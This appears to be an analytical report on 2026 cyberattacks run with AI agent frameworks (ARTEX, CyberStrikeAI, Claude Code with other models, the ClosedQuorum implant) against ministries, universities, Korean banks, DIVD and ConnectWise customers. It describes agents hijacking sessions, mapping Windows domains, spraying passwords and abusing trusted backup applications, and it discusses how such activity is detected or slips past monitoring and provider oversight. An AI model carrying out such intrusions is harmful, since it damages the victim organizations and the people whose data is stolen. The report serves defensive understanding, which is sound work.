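Vapor Panda used ARTEX to break in and an older backdoor, BLOODALCHEMY, to keep its access. CrowdStrike's account contains no sign that the agents wrote or changed BLOODALCHEMY. Some other ARTEX users have instead installed free remote-control programs that anyone can download, several of which are listed in the FBI's alert. A group that plans to stay in a foreign ministry's network for months has good reason to prefer a program it knows well.

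The choice also helped investigators, because few attackers have BLOODALCHEMY, whereas a free program could belong to anyone, including the victim's own administrators. This may be one reason CrowdStrike confirmed these nine cases so quickly.

### The models behind the campaign

The operator ran ARTEX mainly on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, probably in part because of their low price. In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, and the group was attacking many organizations at once. The choice of a Chinese model is weak evidence about who the attackers are, because DeepSeek is popular with other ARTEX users.

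ARTEX also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. The Hacker News says it was sold by subscription, but that rules out few models. Besides Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, the FBI names GLM, Grok and Kimi as models that attackers can connect to ARTEX, and its list may not be complete.

Knowing which company it was would be useful, because that company could search its records for the dates and targets in CrowdStrike's report and perhaps learn something about who paid for the subscription.

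It is also unclear how the group divided the work between the two models. An operator might use a cheap model for most of the work and an expensive one for harder problems, or might keep a second model as a backup in case one provider closes the account.

### CrowdStrike's reading and its forecast

CrowdStrike calls the campaign "an escalation in China-nexus use of AI agents". It believes that groups linked to China had previously used agents to help with one break-in at a time, while Vapor Panda used them to run many at once under a person's direction. It thinks the group's mission is still to gain access to networks, and that the agents let a small team do this at more organizations than it could by hand.

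That reading fits the evidence reasonably well. Foreign ministries and think tanks have always been Vapor Panda's targets, and BLOODALCHEMY is a tool for keeping long-term access to a network. The 19 American organizations fit less well, because drug companies and banks are far from the group's usual interests. Somebody may have given the group new instructions as well as a new tool. CrowdStrike cannot rule that out from the transcripts it recovered unless they include the orders the operator received.

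According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike also points out that most of the campaign's parts are publicly available. ARTEX is free, and anyone can subscribe to a model. The group supplied the targets, stolen files and backdoor. An experienced espionage group already has its own, so it could run a similar campaign without much preparation.

CrowdStrike therefore expects more groups linked to China to adopt such frameworks within the next twelve months, by the end of October 2027. This forecast is fairly safe, since Microsoft had already reported that Storm-0940 was using ARTEX.

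Microsoft has now named six groups as users of ARTEX, four of them new additions, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026). Two of the four, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, are Chinese. Their addition may not confirm the forecast CrowdStrike made weeks earlier, because both groups may already have been using ARTEX by then, and one of them could be Vapor Panda under Microsoft's name for it.

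Kapko reports that CrowdStrike's own counts also rose, from about 45 attacks by AI agents in September to 126 in October, with a day of the month still to go. These figures cover all attackers, not just Chinese ones, and part of the increase may come from CrowdStrike getting better at recognizing such attacks. The growth rate cannot last, because if the number kept almost tripling every month, CrowdStrike would be counting tens of millions of attacks a month by the end of its forecast period.

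## Kaspersky's report: attacks on educational institutions with CyberStrikeAI

Kaspersky's case involved far fewer victims than CrowdStrike's, but Kaspersky worked out when the agent was active inside one victim's network. The agent did some of its work in minutes, though the whole intrusion took more than two weeks.

### The victims and what they lost

The attacks took place in September and October 2026, according to *Des cyberattaques pilotées par l’IA contre des établissements d’enseignement* (2026), an article on the African news site Afriquinfos. Zorz does not name the African and Latin American countries where the victims were, or say how many institutions the attackers breached. The victims were in several countries, so there must have been at least a few, but nothing suggests a number close to the 200 organizations on Vapor Panda's list.

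At least one of the educational institutions attacked was probably a university, a college or a large school, since it had its own database server and a Windows network with several machines of value to an attacker.

The attackers stole login details from several machines and exported data. Zorz mentions one database export and Afriquinfos mentions "databases", but neither describes the contents. A university's databases typically hold students' names, addresses and grades, and often payment records. The attackers had also captured domain administrator accounts, which gave them access to nearly everything on the network, so they may have taken more than Kaspersky could trace.

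The motive is hard to infer from this. Afriquinfos calls the attackers cybercriminals, but it may be using the word loosely for people who break into computers. A thief could sell a student database, and an intelligence service could use one because some of the students will later work for the government.

### The model on the attackers' server

CyberStrikeAI is a free penetration-testing framework that the company ThreatBook discontinued after attackers misused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). As with ARTEX, a person sets the objective and a language model chooses the commands. The controller passes each command to an implant on the victim's machine, and the implant runs it and sends back the result.

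The implant contains no AI. Afriquinfos compares it to a conventional remote-control tool, and programs of that kind are decades old.

The implant and the model work together like a school caretaker repairing the heating with an engineer on the phone from another city. The engineer asks for a gauge reading or tells the caretaker to close a valve, and the caretaker does it and reports the result. They repeat this until the heating works, although the caretaker learns hardly anything about boilers. Similarly, someone watching only the implant could record every action but would not learn the reason for it, or whether a person or a model had chosen it.

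Zorz and Afriquinfos both write that the AI ran on the attackers' server. This could mean that the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, or that the server sent each request to a company's model over the internet. Afriquinfos adds that the implant itself did not connect to AI services, which leaves open whether the server did. A company's model seems more likely, because a rented control server seldom has the hardware for a large model.

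Zorz does not name the model, so outsiders don't know which company might have records of the attack, or whether any company does.

Attackers could also connect the implant directly to a model. In September, Fetterman (2026) described a Windows implant that does this, called ClosedQuorum, in *The Closed Quorum*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco. ClosedQuorum queries several commercial models for its next step, counts their answers and acts on the winning one, as Neely (2026) explains in *When command and control moves into model APIs*. The models can include DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Once someone has installed the implant and given it login details for the models, it is designed to run without an operator issuing each command.

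ClosedQuorum may never have been used in a real attack. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that no such use has been confirmed, and Neely, who advises companies on technology, notes that the public sample contains only dummy login details. It is still a useful comparison because its design has an obvious weakness. Neely points out that such an implant depends on model providers, which can refuse its requests or block its account, and whose systems may keep traces of those requests.

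A university administrator would probably also be suspicious of a database server that contacted four AI companies, since it has little reason to do so. The implant in Kaspersky's case left no such clue because it exchanged data only with the attackers' server. Blocking every AI service on an institution's network would not have made it any safer from this attack.

### What defenders can see

The victim's machines still had to run the commands, and security software can watch for that. According to Afriquinfos, Kaspersky's monitoring product detected the theft of login details from a machine's memory or files, as well as malicious scheduled tasks. A scheduled task makes Windows start a program at a set time. Administrators use scheduled tasks for backups, and intruders use them to restart an implant after a reboot.

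Both techniques are much older than AI agents, and security software recognizes them whether a person or an AI agent chose them. The attackers still captured the administrator accounts and exported the data. Perhaps the product raised alarms that nobody read in time, or it was running on only some of the machines. Kaspersky may also have installed it after the break-in, as investigators often do. Afriquinfos does not say which of these happened, so the detections show that the attack was recognizable but not whether anyone could have stopped it.

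Defenders can also look at the timing of the commands. Speed alone shows only that software is issuing them. A script for gathering information about machines runs the same commands in the same order on each one and finishes in seconds. If an early result shows that a machine has no second disk, the script still tries to list the files on that disk. A human intruder would skip that command, but only after taking a moment to read the result. An AI agent can also skip it and run a more useful command a few seconds later. Commands that depend on earlier results but come faster than anyone could read those results are therefore a fairly good sign of an AI agent.

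A fast and flexible series of commands does not prove that an AI agent is carrying out an attack. A careful programmer can write a script that handles a missing disk and many other circumstances. Administrators also use AI agents for ordinary maintenance, which produces much the same rhythm of commands, so a defender who treated every such series as an attack would soon interrupt the organization's own staff.

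The rhythm is also little help in identifying which model wrote the commands, and no help in working out what the operator asked for. An investigator with access only to the victim's machines can see that the agent exported a database, but can't tell whether the operator wanted that particular database or had told the agent to look for anything valuable.

### The intrusion from start to finish

Afriquinfos states that the timeline comes from one of the incidents Kaspersky reconstructed. The attacks on the other institutions may have gone differently.

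| Stage | Length | What happened | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and first look around | about a day | Attackers worked by hand from a database server | people |
| Silence | two weeks | no reported activity | nobody, as far as is known |
| Agent's first steps | two minutes | The agent secured its return and surveyed the machine | agent |
| Mapping | about five hours | The agent explored the Windows domain | agent |
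| Second gap | a few days | no reported activity | unclear |
| Last phase | less than an hour | The attackers moved to other machines, took login details and exported data | agent |

Zorz writes that the attackers began the intrusion manually, breaking in through a compromised SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, and spending about a day on reconnaissance. Afriquinfos says they worked manually from a compromised server to collect information and prepare their tools, so the server could already have been under someone's control when they started. Some criminals break into networks only to sell access to others. Nothing published shows that this happened here, but it would explain how the attackers were able to start from that server.

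A database server is a good place for an intruder to start because many other machines have to be able to reach it. It may also contain the data the intruder wants.

Kaspersky then saw no activity from the attackers for two weeks. They may have been setting up CyberStrikeAI or working on other victims, or one group may have handed the access to another. Some intruders also wait deliberately to see whether anyone has noticed them. The gap is not evidence of how well the agent works, since the attackers had not yet installed it.

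The gain in speed is clearest in the agent's first two minutes, when it set up a way to return and found out what kind of machine it was on. A person working by hand would have needed longer just to read the output. But an ordinary script could have done both jobs just as quickly, because they are nearly the same on every Windows machine and a programmer can prepare for them.

Mapping the domain is a better test of an agent. A Windows domain has a central directory of users, machines and groups, with rules about who may do what. A university's directory may list tens of thousands of students and staff, many of whom have left. An intruder who wants an administrator's powers has to find a chain of permissions that leads to them. For example, an ordinary account may belong to a group whose members can reset a technician's password, and the technician may have administrator's rights on the machine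 where a domain administrator logs in. No single entry in the directory looks dangerous, and often nobody at the institution has checked what the entries allow in combination.

The agent spent about five hours on this. Free software that testers have used for years can copy a directory's contents much faster, but somebody then has to work out which of the thousands of connections are useful. The agent may have spent much of the five hours doing that, and some of it waiting for slow machines to respond. Kaspersky's timeline alone doesn't show how long each took.

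A few days later, the agent moved to other machines, took login details from several of them and exported the data, all in less than an hour. The attackers compromised the domain administrator accounts three to four days after the agent was installed, so they probably did this during that hour or shortly before it. The last phase may have been so quick because the mapping had already given the agent a list of the important machines.

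According to the headline of ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026), the data theft took less than 60 minutes. That is correct for the last phase, but a reader could easily mistake it for the length of the whole attack.

### How much of the time the agent worked

The agent's three known periods of work total about six hours, or about 6 to 8 percent of the three to four days between its installation and the capture of the administrator accounts. The agent may have done other work that the news accounts leave out, but only a large amount of it would raise that percentage substantially. The intrusion lasted 18 or 19 days, counting from the first day of manual work.

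The second gap is harder to explain than the first, because by then the agent was installed and had a map of the domain. A model does not need three days to plan its next step. The agent had most likely reached its objective and not yet been given another. A person sets the objectives, so if the first was to map the domain, the agent would have stopped when the map was finished. The operator then had to read the results and decide what to do with them, and may have been busy with other victims or off for the weekend. Zorz reports that the attackers mostly restarted their controller during business hours, which also suggests that the operation depended on someone being at work.

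Another possibility is that the agent got stuck. Models sometimes try the same thing over and over or wait for a result that never comes, and an operator who did not check on the agent would not have noticed. But this would probably have left failed commands on the victim's machines, and Zorz does not mention any from those days.

Other attackers move through networks much faster. According to CrowdStrike figures reported in SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another, a measure called "breakout time". The fastest group took 27 seconds. In one case, attackers started copying out data within four minutes of getting in.

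The attackers in Kaspersky's case took about 18 days to move to another machine, roughly 900 times CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for criminal groups. Even counting only its working time, the agent spent five hours mapping the domain before the first reported move, about ten times the average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because breakout time ends when intruders reach a second machine, even if it turns out to be useless, while this agent surveyed the whole domain first and then took what it needed from several machines at once. CrowdStrike's average also leaves out intruders who tried and failed to reach a second machine. Still, the case does not support the idea that an attack with an AI agent is necessarily over before anyone can react.

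The agent clearly saved labor. Somebody had to supply the objectives, but nobody had to spend five hours reading directory listings. An operator with a dozen victims would save a dozen times as much labor, and could leave each victim waiting while working on the others. That could explain the long gaps, but Kaspersky's timeline covers only one victim, which isn't enough to confirm it.

The institution's best opportunity to stop the attack was during the gaps. If the agent used one of the malicious scheduled tasks to make sure it could return, as seems likely, an alarm could have sounded within two minutes of the installation. The administrators would then have had about three days to disconnect the server. An alarm during the last phase would have left them less than an hour, perhaps at night. Many schools and universities have few people to read alarms and nobody on duty at weekends, so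 an alarm on Friday evening might go unread until Monday. In this case, that could have been too late.

### Whether Kaspersky's analysis was the first

Kaspersky claims its report is the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack automated with AI, and CNews repeats the claim in its headline. Earlier analyses fit some parts of that description.

*APT28's Toolkit* (Underhill, December 2025) discusses Picus Security's analysis of LameHug, a malicious program that uses a language model to generate its commands. LameHug belongs to APT28, a group linked to the Russian government that broke into the US Democratic Party's systems in 2016. The analysis is technical and concerns a real attacker, but Underhill describes the commands as basic and the program as strikingly clumsy for such an advanced group. Writing a few simple commands requires much less of a model than running an attack.

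Anthropic's 2025 report is a stronger rival. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that Anthropic itself described the campaign as the first documented one of its scale. The model did much of the work of attacking real organizations. However, Anthropic learned of the campaign as the model's provider, so it could see the attackers' requests more easily than what happened on the victims' machines. The reverse was true for Kaspersky.

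Unit 42 analyzed two campaigns in Latin America that are closer in subject. In one, intruders stole data from a Mexican transportation organization and attacked federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers kept their own copies of NextChat, a chat interface for language models, on their attack servers. This suggests that people asked a chatbot for help and then decided for themselves what to do. If so, the attacks were AI-assisted rather than automated, and they do not contradict Kaspersky's claim.

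Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a case in which researchers captured a complete, multi-stage attack that an agent running on a DeepSeek model carried out by itself after a single chat message. The agent belonged to a real attacker and was more independent than the one in Kaspersky's case, where people did the first part by hand. However, at least one of its attempts to break in failed, whereas Kaspersky could follow the agent in its case through a victim's network to the stolen data.

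Cisco Talos published two analyses that autumn. Fetterman's title calls ClosedQuorum the first reported autonomous implant of its kind, but it may never have been used against anyone, so it does not count as a real attack on organizations. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026), published on October 29, describes another controller with built-in AI, which Talos had observed in use. That analysis covers the attackers' software, whereas Kaspersky reconstructed what happened to a victim.

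CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda, also from October 29, is the strongest evidence against the claim. It covers attacks on real organizations by agents that chose their own commands, and it explains how the agents got into a pharmaceutical company and a Greek government body. It is a detailed technical analysis by any ordinary standard, and it came out four days before Kaspersky's. The claim was therefore out of date when it appeared, though Kaspersky may well have finished its text before CrowdStrike published, since four days is very little time to write and check such a report.

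Of these analyses, Kaspersky's stands out because it follows an agent through one victim's network and gives the length of each stage, including those when nothing happened. CrowdStrike's published figures for Vapor Panda are mostly totals for a whole campaign, and they don't show how long each victim had to react.

The word "automated" in the headline is also a slight exaggeration. People started the intrusion, decided when to install the agent and set its objectives, and they may be why it was idle for days.

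## Other attacks with ARTEX: South Korean banks, a Dutch security institute and ConnectWise

Attackers had already used ARTEX on a large scale in the four weeks before Vapor Panda's campaign began, against South Korean banks, a Dutch volunteer organization and customers of the American software company ConnectWise. The evidence for the South Korean attacks comes from the attacker's own files, which a security company found. The Dutch organization had its systems investigated and published the result. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft saw the attackers trying to sign in to its cloud service.

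### The South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, several South Korean financial institutions reported data thefts. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7, connected the thefts to an ARTEX user whom the company did not assign to any group it tracks. The victims include Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, three of the country's largest banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays a BleepingComputer article, the attacks exposed personal data and credit card information, and some caused outages.

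Seven institutions had disclosed breaches by October 8. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), citing the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, reports that the breaches affected 25,000 people at Shinhan and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. CrowdStrike stressed that the number of organizations affected was unconfirmed, so a different intruder may have breached some of the seven, and other victims may not have come forward.

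Shinhan is a large bank, so 25,000 people is a small fraction of its customers. That fits what is known about the systems the attacker reached. At one bank, the attacker reached a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and at another, a system that employees use to work from their phones. Systems like these hold records on some customers but don't hold accounts or move money, and banks usually guard them less closely.

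On October 6, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the affected companies about phishing and loan scams. If the stolen data showed who had applied for a loan and where, a caller could easily use it to pass for someone from the bank.

CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, Coker reports. The server there was running ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder of instructions in Chinese on how a language model should conduct a penetration test. The instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike considers the attacker's main one. Open folders there contained ARTEX's settings and the histories of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, a tool made by the American AI company Anthropic, along with the notes that Claude Code keeps from one session to the next.

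These files are the best evidence of ARTEX in any of the three cases because they come from the attacker's side. BleepingComputer says they could be linked to the bank attacks with high confidence because their targets overlapped with banks named in earlier news reports. There is still a little doubt about how much of the work ARTEX did, as the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says the server hosting ARTEX was "likely" used against the banks.

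### What "Claude agents" means in the bank case

The files suggest that ARTEX played a larger part than Claude in the attacks on the banks, although several headlines gave the two equal weight. According to Coker, the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services, and asked Claude for help finding Korean Telegram groups where people sell stolen data. However, the instructions for penetration tests were in a Claude Code file, so the attacker may also have used Claude Code for some of the hacking.

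Claude Code is an agent framework for programmers. It normally runs on Anthropic's Claude models, but users can connect it to another company's model, much as they can with ARTEX. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a fast, cheap DeepSeek model, and CrowdStrike found that some of the Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Bot Mutiny points out that the published findings do not identify the model used in the other sessions. "Claude agents" could mean Claude models, Anthropic's software running another company's model, or a mix of the two.

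The difference affects how easily AI companies can catch such attackers. Anthropic can search its records for sessions that ran on its own models, but it may have no record of the conversation when its software sends the requests to Grok. DeepSeek was probably no better placed to catch the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek's customer was the reseller, and closing that account would have cut off everyone else who bought access there.

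### The résumé

In one Claude Code session, the user asked for a résumé for a security researcher, giving an age of 26 and an education at South China University of Technology in Guangdong. Based on these details, the attacker "may be" a 26-year-old in that province, according to *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026). CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably the attacker's, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company cannot confirm this.

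The guess is reasonable, because someone careless enough to leave two servers open could well have used the same tool for hacking and for job applications. But people also write résumés for friends or invent them, and more than one person may have used the server.

CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and was motivated by money. The evidence for a financial motive is mixed. The attacker asked where to sell Korean data, which spies seldom do, but Bot Mutiny reports that the files showed no specific plan to make money. The attacker may have stolen the data before considering who would buy it. A professional thief would normally know that beforehand, so this looks more like the work of a skilled intruder who was new to selling stolen data.

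If the résumé is genuine, the attacker was not a beginner at security, so the case is weaker evidence than it first seems for the FBI's worry that ARTEX lets people with minimal skills run complex attacks. In CrowdStrike's view, the case does show that one person looking for money can carry out several intrusions in a short time.

### The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a group of volunteers who search for security flaws in other people's systems and warn the owners free of charge. An attacker broke into DIVD's own systems on the evening of September 21. DIVD CSIRT, which handles these warnings, lists the break-in among its cases as an attack "involving AI agents".

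DIVD went public three days later, and on November 25 it published a full reconstruction, made with the Dutch security company Merlon. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, summarizes the reconstruction. Merlon says it knows of almost no other fully public investigation of an attack with AI agents. Because DIVD tells other organizations about their security flaws, it could hardly keep quiet about its own. As a result, outsiders know more about DIVD's case than about most of the organizations on Vapor Panda's list.

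The attacker got in through two unreported flaws in Zammad, the software DIVD uses to handle requests for help. Such flaws are called zero-days because the software's makers have had zero days to fix them. In early October, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) already described the attack as the work of AI agents.

When an administrator logged in to Zammad, the agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds. This let it do anything the administrator could, without knowing the password. The attacker then used the second flaw to get root access, which is full control of the server.

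Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that the agent took full control in seconds, presumably counted from the administrator's login. The attacker first had to reach Zammad and then wait for somebody to log in, so the time from first contact to full control must have been longer.

The 1.3 seconds that made the headlines is not a very good measure of what the agent could do. A language model often takes longer than that just to read a result and answer, so the agent had probably prepared a small program that waited for a login and reacted automatically. Human hackers have used programs like that for a long time.

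In about 26 hours, the agent wrote 990 scripts, each a small program for a single task. That is about one every minute and a half. DIVD estimates that a person would have written a few dozen at most. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, since a person would reuse a script, whereas an agent can write a new one each time. Still, a new script can be tailored to the exact machine and the last result.

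### Who found the flaws

The most important open question about the Dutch case is where the two zero-days came from. In CISA's view, agent frameworks do not change the weaknesses attackers use, and Vapor Panda's agents mostly succeeded by exploiting familiar kinds of mistakes. If ARTEX found two unknown flaws in Zammad and worked out how to combine them, that would go well beyond anything reported in Vapor Panda's campaign.

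But the attacker may have known about the flaws already. Zammad's code is public, so anyone can search it for flaws, by hand or with a language model, and save what they find for later. The agent would then only have had to exploit them. Paganini's headline credits the agent with chaining the flaws together, which could be true whether or not the agent found them.

DIVD found several vulnerabilities in Zammad while investigating the break-in, including one that lets an attacker run code on the server. Finding a flaw in the program evidently didn't require great expertise, which makes it more plausible that the agent found one, but just as plausible that a person did.

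Merlon's chief, Earth Grob, says any motivated amateur can now carry out attacks like this, because the programs are free and require little knowledge. An amateur can download ARTEX and type in a target, but whether Grob is right depends on where the zero-days came from. He has a strong case if the agent supplied them. An attacker who already had them was either not an amateur or had a very good source.

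### What DIVD lost, and the 19 hours

The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk requests, nearly 49,000 email addresses and 34 telephone numbers. Only 4,121 of the email addresses belong to individual people, and another 207 to current or former volunteers. Most of the rest are presumably the general addresses of organizations that DIVD had contacted, many of which are public.

DIVD holds information about flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which is much more valuable than email addresses. It says the attacker did not get any information about vulnerabilities that are still secret. The attacker did have partial access to old emails about vulnerabilities and to lists of vulnerable systems. This hardly matters for owners who fixed the problem when DIVD warned them, but some owners never do, and an old list can still show an attacker which of their systems are vulnerable.

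After breaching the helpdesk, the attacker also obtained administrator rights in Confluence and Jira, which DIVD's volunteers use to write documents together and track projects. The intrusion stopped there because DIVD had divided its network into separate parts, so that control of one does not give access to the next.

DIVD's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, on the evening of Monday, September 21. The volunteers, many of whom presumably have jobs, acted on it 19 hours later, on Tuesday afternoon or evening, and took another nine hours to shut off all of the attacker's access. WATTBA concludes that the weak point was the time between alarm and action rather than detection.

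That conclusion is hard to dispute. The agent was noisy enough for ordinary monitoring to detect it almost at once, and nearly all of its 26 hours came after the alarm. Kaspersky's victim had its best chance to stop the attack during days when nothing happened. DIVD had no such pauses, but someone there still had most of a day to intervene. It is less clear how much an early reaction would have saved, because an agent that writes a script every minute and a half can do a lot in the first hour, and WATTBA does not give the hour when the data was taken.

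Afterwards DIVD switched off all its systems in the data center and rebuilt them. It reported the break-in to the police, the Dutch privacy regulator and the national cybersecurity center, and on November 24 it wrote to the people affected. Zammad has since fixed the flaws.

### Whether the Dutch attacker used ARTEX

WATTBA writes that, according to DIVD, the attacker used ARTEX, but nobody knows with which model. It does not explain how the investigators recognized the tool. *Artex* (2026), from the French IT news site LeMagIT, was published two days after the reconstruction and says more cautiously that the institute "seems" to have been attacked with this kind of framework.

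DIVD is in a decent position to know, because it had two months to study the scripts the agent left behind and could by then compare them with ARTEX's code, which was widely available. Agents can leave recognizable traces; McCarthy and Ramati found that those in another campaign labeled their work with task numbers. When DIVD first spoke of AI agents in September, hardly anyone outside China had heard of ARTEX, which would explain why DIVD only named it later.

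The evidence for ARTEX is still weaker here than in South Korea. CrowdStrike found ARTEX and its settings on the attacker's servers, whereas DIVD, judging by press reports of its account, relied on evidence from the victim's side. The attacker probably used ARTEX, and almost certainly used an AI agent of some kind.

### How a supply chain compromise works

The ConnectWise case involved many more organizations. In a supply chain compromise, attackers break into a company that many others rely on, then use the access those others have given it. A burglar who steals a cleaning company's keys can similarly enter every office it cleans, however good the locks are, and a guard who sees someone use the right key has little reason to stop them.

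ConnectWise sells software for managing other organizations' computers. One of its services, Cloud Backup, copies the mail and files that customers keep in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Each organization on Microsoft 365 has its own closed-off area, called a tenant. To copy the data in a tenant, the backup application needs permission to enter it and read much of what it contains. Customers usually grant this permission once and then forget about it.

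The backup application has its own identity and login details. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that the attackers gained control of several such identities. They could then try to enter customers' tenants as the backup application. They did not need customers' passwords or the codes that employees confirm on their phones, because no employee was logging in.

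Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21, attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. Microsoft knows of no other company's name for it. The group usually steals data. It gets in by password spraying or through weaknesses in internet-facing programs, then alters an application the victim already trusts so that it can return and collect mail. Taking over a trusted backup application was a larger version of this method, which the group had used for years.

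### The failed attack before ConnectWise

Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since at least September. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, describes a failed password-spraying campaign immediately before the ConnectWise attack. News reports give three easily confused sets of figures for these weeks.

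| What Storm-0940 did | Extent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords, in the four days to October 14 | 327 accounts at 8 organizations | failed |
| Tried to sign in through ConnectWise's application, from October 15 | more than 2,250 tenants | got into some; number unpublished |
| Attacked organizations with ARTEX, since September | hundreds of organizations | mostly failed; privileged access at "many" |

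Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts in the four-day password campaign, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The peak can't have lasted long, because at that rate the attackers would have made all 151,000 attempts in about 52 minutes. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) adds that more than 111,000 of the attempts came on October 11.

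Most of the attempts were also pointless, because Microsoft's service had already locked the account after too many wrong guesses and was no longer checking the password. These lockouts made up nearly 98 percent of the responses, leaving around 3,000 attempts that could have succeeded, or about ten per account. A person watching would have noticed within a minute or two that nearly all the responses were the same.

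An agent most likely started an ordinary password-guessing program and let it run, since ARTEX leaves the technical work to older software. The 2,900 attempts a minute, which achieved nothing in this case, therefore reflect that software's speed and are little guide to how fast an agent can think.

### The 2,250 tenants

The day after the password campaign ended, the group used the same servers to target ConnectWise. According to Microsoft's summary, which Kapko quotes, the group managed to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants with ARTEX and made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute.

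The rate is the same as the peak of the failed password campaign, so Microsoft may have combined a figure from that campaign with one from the ConnectWise incident. But the attackers may have reached the same speed twice, and Greig does attribute the rate to the ConnectWise incident. If that is correct, they could have tried each of the 2,250 tenants once in less than a minute.

The word "reach" is also vague. It probably means that the agents attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* says. Microsoft has not said how many customers the attackers got into, and it says that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that they looked at or stole anything.

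In some tenants, the agents did more than sign in. Microsoft saw them explore the user directory, change applications' login details so that the hackers could return, and alter accounts, groups and administrator roles. It found evidence of this activity in "multiple customer environments", a phrase that leaves the number unclear.

An agent probably made the most difference in this later work. A simple script can try one stolen credential on 2,250 tenants, but the next steps differ in each tenant because the backup application's permissions and the names of the useful accounts vary. A small team could not explore hundreds of tenants by hand before somebody shut down the service, but agents working in parallel might.

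The group turned to ConnectWise on Thursday, October 15. Two days later, after warnings from Microsoft and others, ConnectWise took Cloud Backup and several other services offline. It began restoring them in phases on October 21 and told customers to keep their connections switched off for the time being. The shutdown stopped the attackers from getting in through the application, but each customer still had to find and reverse any changes the attackers had already made inside its tenant.

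### Three hours to privileged access

In several attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. In the attack Kaspersky reported, the victim lost its administrator accounts three to four days after the attackers installed the agent.

In a university's Windows network, the agent had to find its way from machine to machine, whereas in a cloud service everything is in one place, and an attacker who arrives as a trusted backup application already has considerable access. If some of the three-hour cases involved ConnectWise customers, the stolen access may explain the speed as well as the AI does. But Greig's account places these cases in the group's wider campaign since September, so the group probably attacked at least some of the victims directly, and three hours is very fast for a direct attack.

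Microsoft adds that most of the targeting failed, but that the group still gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations in a brief time", presumably the less well-protected ones. A human team with a low success rate has to choose its targets carefully because every failure takes days, whereas an agent's failure only uses some tokens. The low success rate is therefore not very reassuring, since a hypothetical group that attacks 500 organizations and fails at 450 still has 50 to steal from.

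Microsoft also stresses that agents work at night, on weekends and on holidays. In Kaspersky's case, the restarts during business hours suggest that the operators may work only during those hours.

### How Microsoft connected ConnectWise with Storm-0940

ConnectWise had published the internet addresses its attackers used. According to Greig, Microsoft found the same addresses in its own investigations of Storm-0940. This is unlikely to be a coincidence because the addresses appeared in both operations within days, although attackers sometimes rent servers that others have used.

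Matching addresses show that the same servers took part in both attacks, but not what software they were running. Microsoft states without qualification that the group used ARTEX, and neither Greig nor Kapko reports how Microsoft knows. The company can see more than almost anyone because every attempt to sign in to Microsoft 365 goes through its systems, and a company of its size would take a risk by naming a tool on a hunch. The claim is very likely true, but outsiders have only Microsoft's word for it, whereas CrowdStrike has described in some detail the files behind its finding in South Korea.

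### The groups Microsoft named in November

The day Microsoft published its findings, its executive vice president Igor Tsyganskiy wrote that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been going on since early October, and that ConnectWise was "one of many". The security company Zscaler reported the same day that attacks with ARTEX had spread far beyond South Korea, to dozens of industries in several countries.

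Microsoft named some of the attackers in its list of November 25: Storm-0940; the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon; the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet; and Storm-3358. Salt Typhoon is the best known of them because American officials found in 2024 that it had broken into several of the largest US telephone companies.

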